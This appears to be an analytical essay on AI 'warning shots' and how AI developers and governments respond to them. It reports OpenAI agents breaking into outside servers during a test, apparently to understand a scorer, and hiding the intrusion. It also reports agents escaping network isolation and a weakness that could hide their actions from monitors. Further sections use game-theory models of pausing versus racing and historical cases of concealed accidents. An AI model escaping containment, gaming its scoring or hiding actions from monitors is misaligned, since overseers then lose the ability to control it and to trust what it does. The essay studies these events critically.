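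The largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold for longer, until 28 August by OpenAI's later account. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued throughout, so the two-week training pause affected one important part of OpenAI's work but did not stop its AI development.

OpenAI also cites a reason for slowing down besides the attack. On 7 August, it announced that it couldn't rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, and that the rules required OpenAI to slow work on the model until it had adequate safeguards. Because OpenAI cites both developments, it's unclear how long it would have paused over the attack alone.

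The changes to monitoring may last longer than the pauses. Before July, OpenAI's monitors didn't cover every training run or every use of its models with tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models above a certain ability. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. Its willingness to accept that expense suggests it didn't consider the incident trivial.

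Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also reported incidents. In a post at the end of August, it said it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic built a tool to block any apparent attempt at escaping a test, end the task and alert a person.

### The second escape

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient. On 20 September, about two months after the upgrades, an agent in a training run that should have had no internet access reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models.

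Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's first repair, after July, cut many of the connections through which the company's models might reach the internet, but kept some for routine services such as logging and checking passwords. During the second pause, OpenAI used other AI agents to look for weaknesses, and they found some in almost every one of these services.

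This supports the sceptics' point about patches, with a qualification. In July, the test environment had a hole and the agents were willing to use it. OpenAI worked on both problems, but much of its immediate work was closing holes, and a model with the same inclination found another. OpenAI then decided to train its frontier models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards. It cited the current state of alignment research as one reason, which amounts to conceding that it can't yet rely on the models to stay contained.

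The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had ended the September pause and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says the pause lasted 11 days. It was slightly shorter than the August pause but broader, because it covered internal use of the frontier models as well as reinforcement learning.

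Outsiders can't easily judge whether eleven days were enough. The Tribune quotes OpenAI's finding that agents had no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from the monitors. A day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published a pilot review from earlier in the year that had found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards. The Straits Times notes that the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

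OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters in late September. This is harder for the sceptics to explain than the pauses, because the evidence concerned the model's behaviour rather than a security flaw. The company acted on it without a public disaster and at some commercial cost.

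### What the incidents show about misalignment

Nobody at OpenAI wanted the July attack, so it counts as misalignment even if a faulty scoring rule caused it. METR judged that the agents' main aim seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, not stealing the answers. This resembles reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. OpenAI lists reward hacking among the misaligned behaviours that become more dangerous as models become more capable.

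The evidence for this much is good, because investigators had records of what the agents did on real computers. The Straits Times also reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the attack wasn't an isolated case.

None of this evidence shows that the agents had a lasting aim of their own, like Agent-4's plan to shape its successor. Breaking into a server and hiding the break-in could both help an agent get a high score on a single test. The attempts at concealment are still worrying, because they make a period without known incidents harder to interpret.

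The circumstances of these incidents limit what we can infer about other models. Business Standard reports that the models in the July test were running without their usual safety guardrails because OpenAI expected them to stay inside the test environment. Their behaviour is therefore weaker evidence about the versions the public uses. The agents that broke out during OpenAI's security checks in the autumn are weaker evidence still, since OpenAI had told them to try. Their success shows that they could escape, but not whether they would have done so unprompted.

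People who disagree about AI takeover can still agree about most of the facts. Someone who thinks takeover is far-fetched can accept that agents will break into other people's computers to do well at a task, and conclude that the agents need better containment. Someone more worried will see the same behaviour as an early version of what would make a stronger system uncontrollable. OpenAI's first measures, which included stronger isolation and wider monitoring, make sense on either view, but a long halt makes sense mainly on the more worried one.

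### Opinion changed more than policy

The incidents persuaded many people inside the industry, or at least led them to speak out. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked the American government to pace AI development. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes one signatory, Jasmine Wang, who counted 1,386 names including her own and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all employees at the leading AI companies. This seems hard to reconcile with the prediction market's 7%, though many of those who signed may have been worried already, and some may not work on making AI more capable.

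The heads of the companies changed their public positions too. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes it as a call for a global slowdown and reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. According to KJZZ, the Hugging Face attack also contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher whose warnings drew lawmakers' attention.

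A visible incident did change opinion, as some had expected, without being a catastrophe. But even when minds change inside a company, the people who find the evidence may lose their influence. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Two of the three had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They say the company used a pretext to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. The three also warned that their dismissal was making former colleagues more afraid to speak, which could happen under either account if those colleagues are unsure what they may share with outsiders.

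President Trump refused to slow AI down. The Associated Press and CBS News reported in late September that he had promised never to "stifle" it and had said the country would not put on the brakes. Sputnik reported that he also dismissed the idea that AI could take over the world and argued that the United States couldn't let China take the lead.

At his administration's request, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls in September, and on 3 December they met officials to discuss how to carry it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the agreed deadlines. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. The companies are also to announce how they will check that models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways, a commitment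 that clearly reflects the summer's incidents. By the end of January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls. None of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic chose all of their pauses themselves. When OpenAI slowed Astra in August, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. As of early December, coverage of the pauses and the accord mentioned no government order for a national slowdown, in the United States or elsewhere. Members of Congress have proposed measures including an AI Kill Switch Act, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu.

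On government action, the evidence so far favours the sceptics. But the attack was less than five months ago, and even quick legislation often takes longer. At the end of November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing.

### How much time a company pause buys

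On 30 November, Amodei announced a longer delay than either of OpenAI's training pauses (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. It was therefore not a direct response to a warning shot, although it came after months of argument about several.

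Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to make all the leading companies wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate what these measures would achieve. The six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits, so the eventual run starts with better methods. Keeping to the 14-day rule throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days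 would delay it by about two months. The estimates are very uncertain, but they show that the length of a pause can be a poor guide to the time it gains, because the gain depends on how much of the work stops.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming that a company has paused. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The post still concludes that the schedule changed, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to resume.

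Developers have therefore slowed down without a new law, as some people hoped, but only for days or weeks at a time, far short of the couple of years some had imagined. A national slowdown would differ in more than length, because it would bind every company in the country and would not end when one of them was satisfied with its own repairs. Amodei supports legal limits on speed but still calls a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

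## The choice to pause when a rival is close behind

The usual reason for continuing after a warning is Amodei's worry that an authoritarian state might build advanced AI first. A government could fully believe a memo like the one about Agent-4 and still continue if it expected its rival to overtake it during a pause. The strength of this reason depends on how likely the system is to be misaligned, how bad the rival's victory would be, and what the rival would do during the pause. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how these factors combine.

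### A worked example

This example is hypothetical, and its numbers are not estimates. A leader and a rival are racing to build advanced AI, and the rival is so close behind that the two are effectively level. They use similar methods, so a fault in one system probably exists in the other, and both governments put the chance of misalignment at 10%. The leader's safety team then finds evidence that is five times as likely to appear if the system is misaligned as if it isn't, and both governments see it. This raises the odds of misalignment from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of 5/14, or about 36%.

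Each government values finishing first with a safe system at 1, the other side finishing first with a safe system at 0.3, and a loss of control at 0, whoever's system causes it. Each can race or pause. A pause repairs the system of the side that pauses. A side that races while the other pauses always finishes first, and if both do the same thing, each finishes first half the time. Once the evidence is in, each side can expect the following:

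- If both pause, the winner's system is safe, so each side expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.65.
- If both race, they get the same 0.65, but only if the winner's system happens to be safe: 9/14 × 0.65 ≈ 0.42.
- A side that races alone is sure to win, with a system that may be misaligned: 9/14 × 1 ≈ 0.64.
- A side that pauses alone has to hope that the other's system is safe: 9/14 × 0.3 ≈ 0.19.

Before the evidence, the fraction was 9/10 instead of 9/14.

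| Chance of misalignment | Both pause | Both race | Race alone | Pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.585 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 36% | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.19 |

At 10%, racing is better than pausing whatever the rival does. It yields 0.90 instead of 0.65 if the rival pauses, and 0.585 instead of 0.27 if the rival races. So both race and get 0.585, although both would get 0.65 if they both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that people who say "if we don't build it, they will" are usually describing a game like this, but it disputes that description.

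At 36%, racing is still better against a rival that races, but pausing is now very slightly better against a rival that pauses (0.65 versus 0.64). This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause. It is stable for both sides to pause or for both to race, because neither gains by changing course alone.

The switch happens at a definite point. Let *p* be the chance of misalignment and *v* the value of a safe rival's lead. A joint pause is worth (1 + *v*)/2 to each side and racing alone is worth 1 − *p*, so pausing alongside the rival is better when

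*p* > (1 − *v*)/2

With *v* at 0.3, the threshold is 35%. It rises to 50% for a government that fears its rival's victory as much as a loss of control (*v* = 0), and falls to 20% for one that finds a rival's lead fairly tolerable (*v* = 0.6).

Evidence that only just crosses the threshold makes a joint pause possible without making it likely. A side that pauses gains less than 0.01 if the rival pauses too, and loses more than 0.2 if the rival races. It should therefore pause only if it thinks the chance that the rival will pause is greater than

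(1 − *p*)(1 − *v*) ÷ *p*(1 + *v*)

If the chance of misalignment is 36%, each side would need to be 97% sure that the other will pause too before choosing to pause, and few governments are that sure of a rival. A second, independent finding of the same strength would raise the chance of misalignment to about 74%, and each side would then need to be only 19% sure. Repeating a result, or confirming it by another method, can therefore matter more than the original discovery, because the two sides need less trust in each other when the evidence is stronger.

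### Changing the assumptions

The example assumes that both sides see the evidence and apply it to themselves, that neither has time to spare, and that a pause works. Changing any one of these assumptions makes racing more attractive, unless the change is to give the leader time to spare.

**Only the leader sees the evidence.** The rival still believes the 10% figure, so it races whatever the leader does. The leader can work this out, and it expects a payoff of 0.19 if it pauses and 0.42 if it races. It therefore races, even though it takes the warning entirely seriously. The leader could show the rival what it found, but the rival might not believe it.

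Suppose the rival sees the evidence and decides that only the leader's system has the fault. Racing then gives the rival 1 instead of 0.65 if the leader pauses, and about 0.60 instead of 0.19 if the leader races. The warning raises the rival's gain from racing against a racing leader from 0.315 to about 0.40, because the rival now trusts its own system more than the leader's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium".

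If the leader agreed that the rival's system was safe, it could let the rival win. That would be worth 0.3 to the leader, but racing would still be worth 0.47. With these values, the leader should step aside only when the chance that its own system is misaligned exceeds 70%. So even a government that accepts that its AI is the dangerous one can have a selfish reason to keep racing.

**The leader has months to spare.** If repairs take two months and the rival is four months behind, the leader can pause and still finish first with a safe system. Pausing is then worth 1 and racing on is worth 0.64, so the leader should pause whatever the rival does. OpenBrain's two-month lead left no such margin. A leader that is sure to win by racing but might lose by pausing should still pause if it thinks it has more than about a 56% chance of finishing first after the pause. That threshold would be 86% at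 the original 10% chance of misalignment, so stronger evidence of misalignment can justify a pause even when the lead is shorter.

If the systems come out of a pause unchanged, a joint pause is worth the same 0.42 as a joint race, while racing alone is worth 0.64. Neither side then has a reason to stop, however strong the evidence. If a pause halves the chance of misalignment, a joint pause becomes stable once that chance exceeds 52% before the pause, instead of 35%. A safety team that wants a pause therefore has to persuade people that the system is dangerous and that the team knows how to use the time to reduce the risk.

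### How much worse is losing control than losing the race?

The example also sets the value of a loss of control at 0, only 0.3 below that of a rival's safe lead. Anyone who thinks a loss of control could kill everybody will find that far too mild. If the value is −1, making a loss of control as bad as a safe lead is good, the threshold falls from 35% to 17.5%. At −2.5 it falls to 10%, and the two sides would already have been in an assurance game before anyone found anything.

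Much of the disagreement among recent models is about this number. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. A country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that slows down for safety while its rival races is always less secure. The formula has no term for disaster, so a warning shot couldn't change the result. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while misalignment is only a prospective one. That fairly describes how many officials think, but a warning shot could make misalignment feel immediate.

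Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman take nearly the opposite view in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that a threat to humanity's existence is also a threat to national survival. They conclude that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, their term for an assurance game, and that cooperation is strategically sound as well as desirable. This follows if governments accept that the danger is that large and reasonably likely. A government that put the chance of misalignment at 1% would see the race this way only if it rated a loss of control at about −34 or worse, in the units of the example.

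Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, leave the number open. In their model, two countries choose between steady and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both pay a cost *c* if either has accelerated. A country that stays steady while the other accelerates still arrives first with probability *x*, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

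(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and an assurance game if *c* is the larger. Setting *x* at 0, *A* at 1 and *B* at 0.3 gives 0.35 on the left, the same threshold as in the worked example. If the steady country still wins three times in ten, the left side drops to 0.14. Restraint becomes much easier when cutting corners doesn't buy much speed.

Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds. AGI might arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries earn something from ordinary progress. Suppose *c* is 0.10, so the net gain from accelerating is 0.25. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, both countries will stay steady as long as doing so earns about 0.03 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, the margin has to be 0.25. A warning shot probably has the best chance of producing restraint while AGI still seems some way off, which is also when people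 find it easiest to dismiss. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a separate series of models and likewise finds that adding risks that accumulate, such as misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that both countries assess the risks and rewards identically. This is a large limitation here, because two of the changes that favoured racing were differences in what the two sides believed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* attributes its more pessimistic result to timing. Countries in Abraham and colleagues' model choose before the race begins, whereas players in *Strategic Preemption* decide whether to deploy a system when their rival is already racing.

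### Pausing while the rival races

In the worked example, a side that pauses alone always loses the race, so its pause protects nobody. Racing is therefore always the better response to a rival that races, however strong the evidence.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that assumption. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and pausing carries none. Racing improves a side's chances without guaranteeing victory. They measure the cost of losing control in multiples of the value of a safe win, and find four possible "worlds". Take two bitter rivals that are exactly level and fairly sure of what it takes to build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues' formulas then give these results:

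- If the cost is below about 1.6, both race. This is the world of Preemption.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to. This is the world of Trust.
- Above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. This is Safe Harmony.

A lone pause can make sense in this model because the side that pauses still finishes first about 18% of the time, and when it does, it averts the danger. The range in which a joint pause is stable starts lower if the sides are less sure what it takes to build superintelligence, or if losing the race is less terrible. A moderate change in either lowers the start of the range from 1.6 to around 0.8.

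The fourth world, Subversion, appears when the leader is well ahead. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the rival races because the pause is its only chance to overtake. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both sides behaved alike, Subversion occurs at costs between about 1.4 and 3.6. A lead long enough to make pausing safe may therefore also tempt the rival to race. The leader may still be right to pause, but its pause alone is no reason to expect the rival to pause too.

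Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the Biden administration's executive order on AI safety and the Bletchley summit, all from 2023. This evidence is weaker than their mathematics. President Trump has since refused to slow AI down, even after the incidents of 2026. The paper is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Neither affects the formulas, which readers can check.

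Like nearly all of these models, this one treats each country as a single player. Roussel and colleagues note that an American government also faces an election every four years, and may prefer choices that bring benefits before the next one.

### What each side knows about the other's progress

A warning shot usually reveals how capable a system is, as well as whether it is misaligned. Every government learned from the reports on the July attack that OpenAI's agents could break into a well-known company's computers. This information about capability has its own effect on a race.

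The standard model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, builds AI first. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 minus its enmity towards the winner, so the 0.3 in the worked example corresponds to an enmity of 0.7. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

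When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter enemy, with an enmity of 1, chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% risk of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would cut the risk to 60%. The leader doesn't choose a higher safety level because that would give the rival a reason to cut corners and overtake it.

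Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities increases the risk of disaster. In their model, when two teams are bitter enemies and their capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows even its own capability. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is nearly level with its rival can see that a small shortcut on safety would decide the race. Adding more teams usually raises the risk too.

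The result depends partly on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck, so the weaker side sometimes gets there first. It calls a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. In this model, two states that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or find that they are close and drastically cut safety. On balance, open information about capabilities is less risky than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive.

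If the rival really is close behind, learning this leads both sides to cut safety, even if openness makes races safer on average. A report on a warning shot could slow a race by showing that a system is dangerous, but it could also speed the race up by showing how close the two sides are. Investigators might be able to publish the evidence of misalignment and withhold some details about capability, though the two are hard to separate in a hacking incident.

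Emery-Xu and colleagues give the Manhattan Project as a historical example. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the American government to delay so that the scientists could do more calculations and tests. The team showed that ignition was improbable, but some members kept worrying until after the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the government favoured speed partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. Germany was much further behind than the Americans feared, and better information might have let the Americans take more time.

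A wide gap doesn't always make a race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others, who found that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. The abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a similar pattern, in which a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* adds that the effect of a gap can change over time. As long as a leader can verify that its rival is years from deployment, it can put safety first. Near the end of the race, the same openness lets the rival see that it is about to lose everything, and the rival may launch an unsafe system in what it regards as self-defence.

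### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In all of these models, the players know the level of risk. In reality, one of the hardest things to know about AI is how much further development can go before a mistake becomes irreversible. Experiments on climate change suggest that this kind of uncertainty especially harms cooperation.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) studies games in which a group suffers a catastrophe unless its members together contribute enough to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold. It reports that when people know where the threshold is, fear of crossing it turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, and collective action becomes virtually assured. Uncertainty about where the threshold is turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, while uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes little difference.

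For example, suppose ten countries must together cut emissions by 100 units. Each unit costs the country that cuts it 1, and every country loses 30 if the total falls short. If the other nine have cut 90 between them, the tenth will pay 10 to avoid losing 30. Now suppose the required total is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150. Cutting one more unit then lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth 0.3 to the country that pays 1 for it. That country stops cutting, although the unit is worth 3 to the ten countries together. If the loss were equally likely to be 20 or 40, rather than certain to be 30, the countries would make the same choices, because the average loss is the same.

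In this illustration, cooperation holds when the threshold is known to lie within a range of 30 units or less, and fails when the range is wider. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted a dividing line of this kind and tested it in the laboratory in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty near the line, so a modest improvement in knowledge there could change behaviour substantially.

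A warning shot mostly shows that a danger exists, but knowing how close it is would be more useful. The July attack made it easier to believe that misaligned agents could do serious harm, but it didn't show how much more capable they would have to be before nobody could stop them. A government can accept that AI development will become too dangerous at some unknown point and still think that the next step is probably safe, and so can its rival. Evidence that tied the danger to something both sides could measure, such as a score on a test of escaping from a closed environment, would probably do more to bring about a joint pause than a more frightening incident would.

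A laboratory game about the climate is only a rough guide to an AI race, where cooperation is likely to be harder because, unlike in the game, there is a prize for coming first. In related experiments, groups did especially badly when they didn't know the odds of where the threshold lay, which is the position governments are in with AI. Groups did better when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and to share the burden fairly. A leader could send such a signal by pausing first for a few weeks, but it would lose those weeks of its lead if the rival didn't follow.

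## Concealing the incident to avoid falling behind

The leader in an AI race can conceal an incident to avoid risking its lead by pausing openly, then either repair the system in private or keep using it. OpenBrain's leadership kept the Agent-4 memo inside the company until a whistleblower leaked it to a newspaper.

### What a company gains by saying nothing

Imagine that a company catches its best model copying files to a server abroad, and about thirty employees know. If the chief executive announces it, the government may order her to stop using the model until investigators find the cause, which could take months. She would have to explain what the model did, which would show competitors how capable it is and perhaps how it got out. She approved the model over the safety team's objections, so people would also ask whether she should keep her job. If she had to stop using the model, her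 rival would know and could speed up.

A government that runs its own AI project has the same reasons to stay silent, and it can classify the evidence so that discussing it is a crime. If the project breaks a treaty, officials also can't explain the accident without admitting to the project.

Some delay in disclosing an incident is sensible. A company whose model has found a security flaw in someone's website should tell the owner before it tells the public, because criminals could use the flaw until the owner fixes it. Taking time to check the facts also prevents false alarms. Delay becomes concealment when a company or government deliberately keeps the incident from people who need to know about it to act.

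As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose a company would lose two months of its lead by disclosing an incident. If it hides the incident, it loses nothing unless the incident comes out, in which case it loses the same two months and another six to investigations and lost trust. From the company's own point of view, hiding is better on average if the chance of exposure is below 2 ÷ 8, or 25%.

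Once the company has denied the incident, silence looks better even at a higher chance of exposure. A late confession does nearly as much damage as exposure, so suppose it would set the company back seven months, compared with eight for exposure. Silence then looks better whenever the chance of exposure is below 7 ÷ 8, or about 88%. A company that would have disclosed the incident at the start, given a 50% chance of exposure, will keep lying at the same odds once it has denied it. A regulator could reduce the incentive to keep lying by treating a late voluntary report much more gently than a cover-up that someone else exposes.

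A company that makes this calculation weighs only its own losses, but much of the harm from secrecy falls on other people. Outside researchers can't help with a fault they don't know about, and in AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain needed several dozen outside researchers to catch Agent-4 lying. A rival that trains its models by similar methods may have the same accident, perhaps with a more capable system. If the incident leaks a year later, people will hear an innocent explanation as an excuse, though they might have believed it in the first week.

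### A secret in the Red Horizon exercise

In 2018 a crisis exercise at Harvard produced something close to a concealed warning shot, apparently by accident. The exercise, Red Horizon, divides up to 70 people from government, the armed forces and industry into teams representing the United States, China, Russia and NATO. Each team gets a confidential briefing on its objectives, then negotiates and moves its forces while dozens of "wargame specialists" run the communications and combat systems. Russia Matters' *Red Horizon* (2018), a notice for a one-day run that winter, describes a crisis in which the North Korean government has collapsed and Chinese troops have moved in.

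*Race Against the AI*, an essay by Harvard's Davis Center, which organises the exercise, describes how the American team's monitoring system crashed, causing the game's AI software to take over the team's forces. The software's goal was to win, and it prepared a nuclear first strike on Russia and China. When the players got their screens back, they saw missile tracks and a countdown from fifty seconds. One specialist cancelled every launch by hand, with about five seconds left, as one participant recalled. The other three teams kept chatting and learned of the incident only at the final debrief.

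The essay doesn't say that the Americans decided to hide the incident. During the countdown they asked each other whether the Russians and Chinese could see the launch, and how to signal that it was an error, so at least some of them had thought of telling the other side. Afterwards they may have chosen silence, or they may simply have gone back to the negotiations, relieved.

This was one run with one American team, and the only account of the incident comes from the organisers, who used it to advertise a later exercise. They did not design the event to test disclosure, and the players faced no penalty for keeping quiet. A proper test would repeat the malfunction with many teams and vary one thing at a time, such as whether the rivals can see the submarines surface. The exercise does show that one side can have a near-disaster on its computers while the other side negotiates without knowing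 about it.

### Kyshtym, Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl

Past accidents are better evidence of what governments do when the stakes are real. The three below all happened in the Soviet Union, an unusually secretive state. They also all eventually became public, and we don't know how many other accidents were successfully concealed.

| | Kyshtym, 1957 | Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
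| What officials hid | An explosion in a nuclear waste store | An anthrax leak from a military plant | The failure of a nuclear reactor |
| From whom | The public at home and abroad | The public, foreign governments and some Soviet leaders | The public and foreign governments |
| How it came out | An émigré scientist wrote about it | Émigrés told a newspaper, and Yeltsin later confirmed it | Swedish workers set off a radiation monitor |
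| How long the secret lasted | About 32 years | About 13 years | Less than three days |
| What followed | American experts dismissed the true account | A decade of accusations, while the weapons programme continued | A treaty on notification within five months |

The Kyshtym accident happened at Mayak, the plant that had made the first Soviet nuclear bomb. Thomas Rabl writes on the Environment & Society Portal that Moscow kept demanding more bombs in less time, and that the plant met the demand by disregarding basic safety. In September 1957 the cooling failed in a tank of radioactive waste, and nobody noticed. The waste heated up until it blew off a 160-ton concrete cover and contaminated an area where 270,000 people lived. The authorities emptied and demolished more than 20 villages without publicly explaining why. The West heard about the accident in 1976, when the émigré scientist Zhores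 Medvedev described it.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) already knew that something had happened. An American regulator's paper quotes a CIA report from May 1958, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified files. According to Rabl, the agency had a clear picture by 1960 but long kept its files from the public to protect the image of the young nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford, the American government's own nuclear site. NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* reported a similar accusation from a citizens' group that had obtained some of the files.

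*The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), an internal CIA memo, advised the director not to publish an unclassified account because the agency could get drawn into the American debate over nuclear safety and waste storage. This supports Rabl's claim about the motive, at least for 1978. But the memo also dismissed a massive explosion in a waste store as "a scientifically incredible event", although a waste tank had exploded. The agency knew about the accident but seems to have misunderstood its cause.

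American scientists misunderstood the Kyshtym accident too. Soran and Stillman's *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, a report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, treated it as a long-standing intelligence puzzle. According to *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019), Soviet records later showed that Medvedev had been much closer to the truth than the Los Alamos report. The case suggests that when a company or state hides an accident, its rivals may not expose it. A government that discovered an accident in a rival's AI project might also keep quiet, because its own citizens would ask whether its systems had the same fault.

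In April 1979, maintenance staff at a military plant in Sverdlovsk failed to replace a filter, and anthrax spores escaped into the air, killing at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how the story came out. That October, a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident with deaths in the thousands, far above the true number. The report gave American analysts a reason to recheck their satellite images and intercepts from the spring, where they found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant.

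The US State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, a secret document from the Carter administration, records that after the accident an intelligence committee saw a high probability of an active biological weapons programme at the site, although the State Department thought the evidence was too weak to support that judgement. Such a programme would break the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. Moscow replied that Washington was trying to speed up the arms race.

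Secrecy kept the cover story believable to outsiders for years, even to an honest and capable expert. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, doubted the American explanation and in 1988 called the meat story completely plausible. He could not visit the city until 1992. His team then mapped where the victims had been, and *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) placed most of them in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

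Soviet leaders had chances to confess, according to internal papers described in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010). In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the West and saying that it was investigating Sverdlovsk. The defence minister objected that this would contradict all previous Soviet statements that the country had never had biological weapons, and the ministry backed down the next day. The earlier denials had made the truth harder to admit. Officials also deceived each other. In May, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev a highly selective history of the programme, so even the country's leader lacked a reliable account.

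Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth about the accident in 1992. By then the Soviet Union had built a replacement plant in Kazakhstan that could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Hiding the accident had therefore protected the programme that caused it, but had also worsened relations with the United States for a decade.

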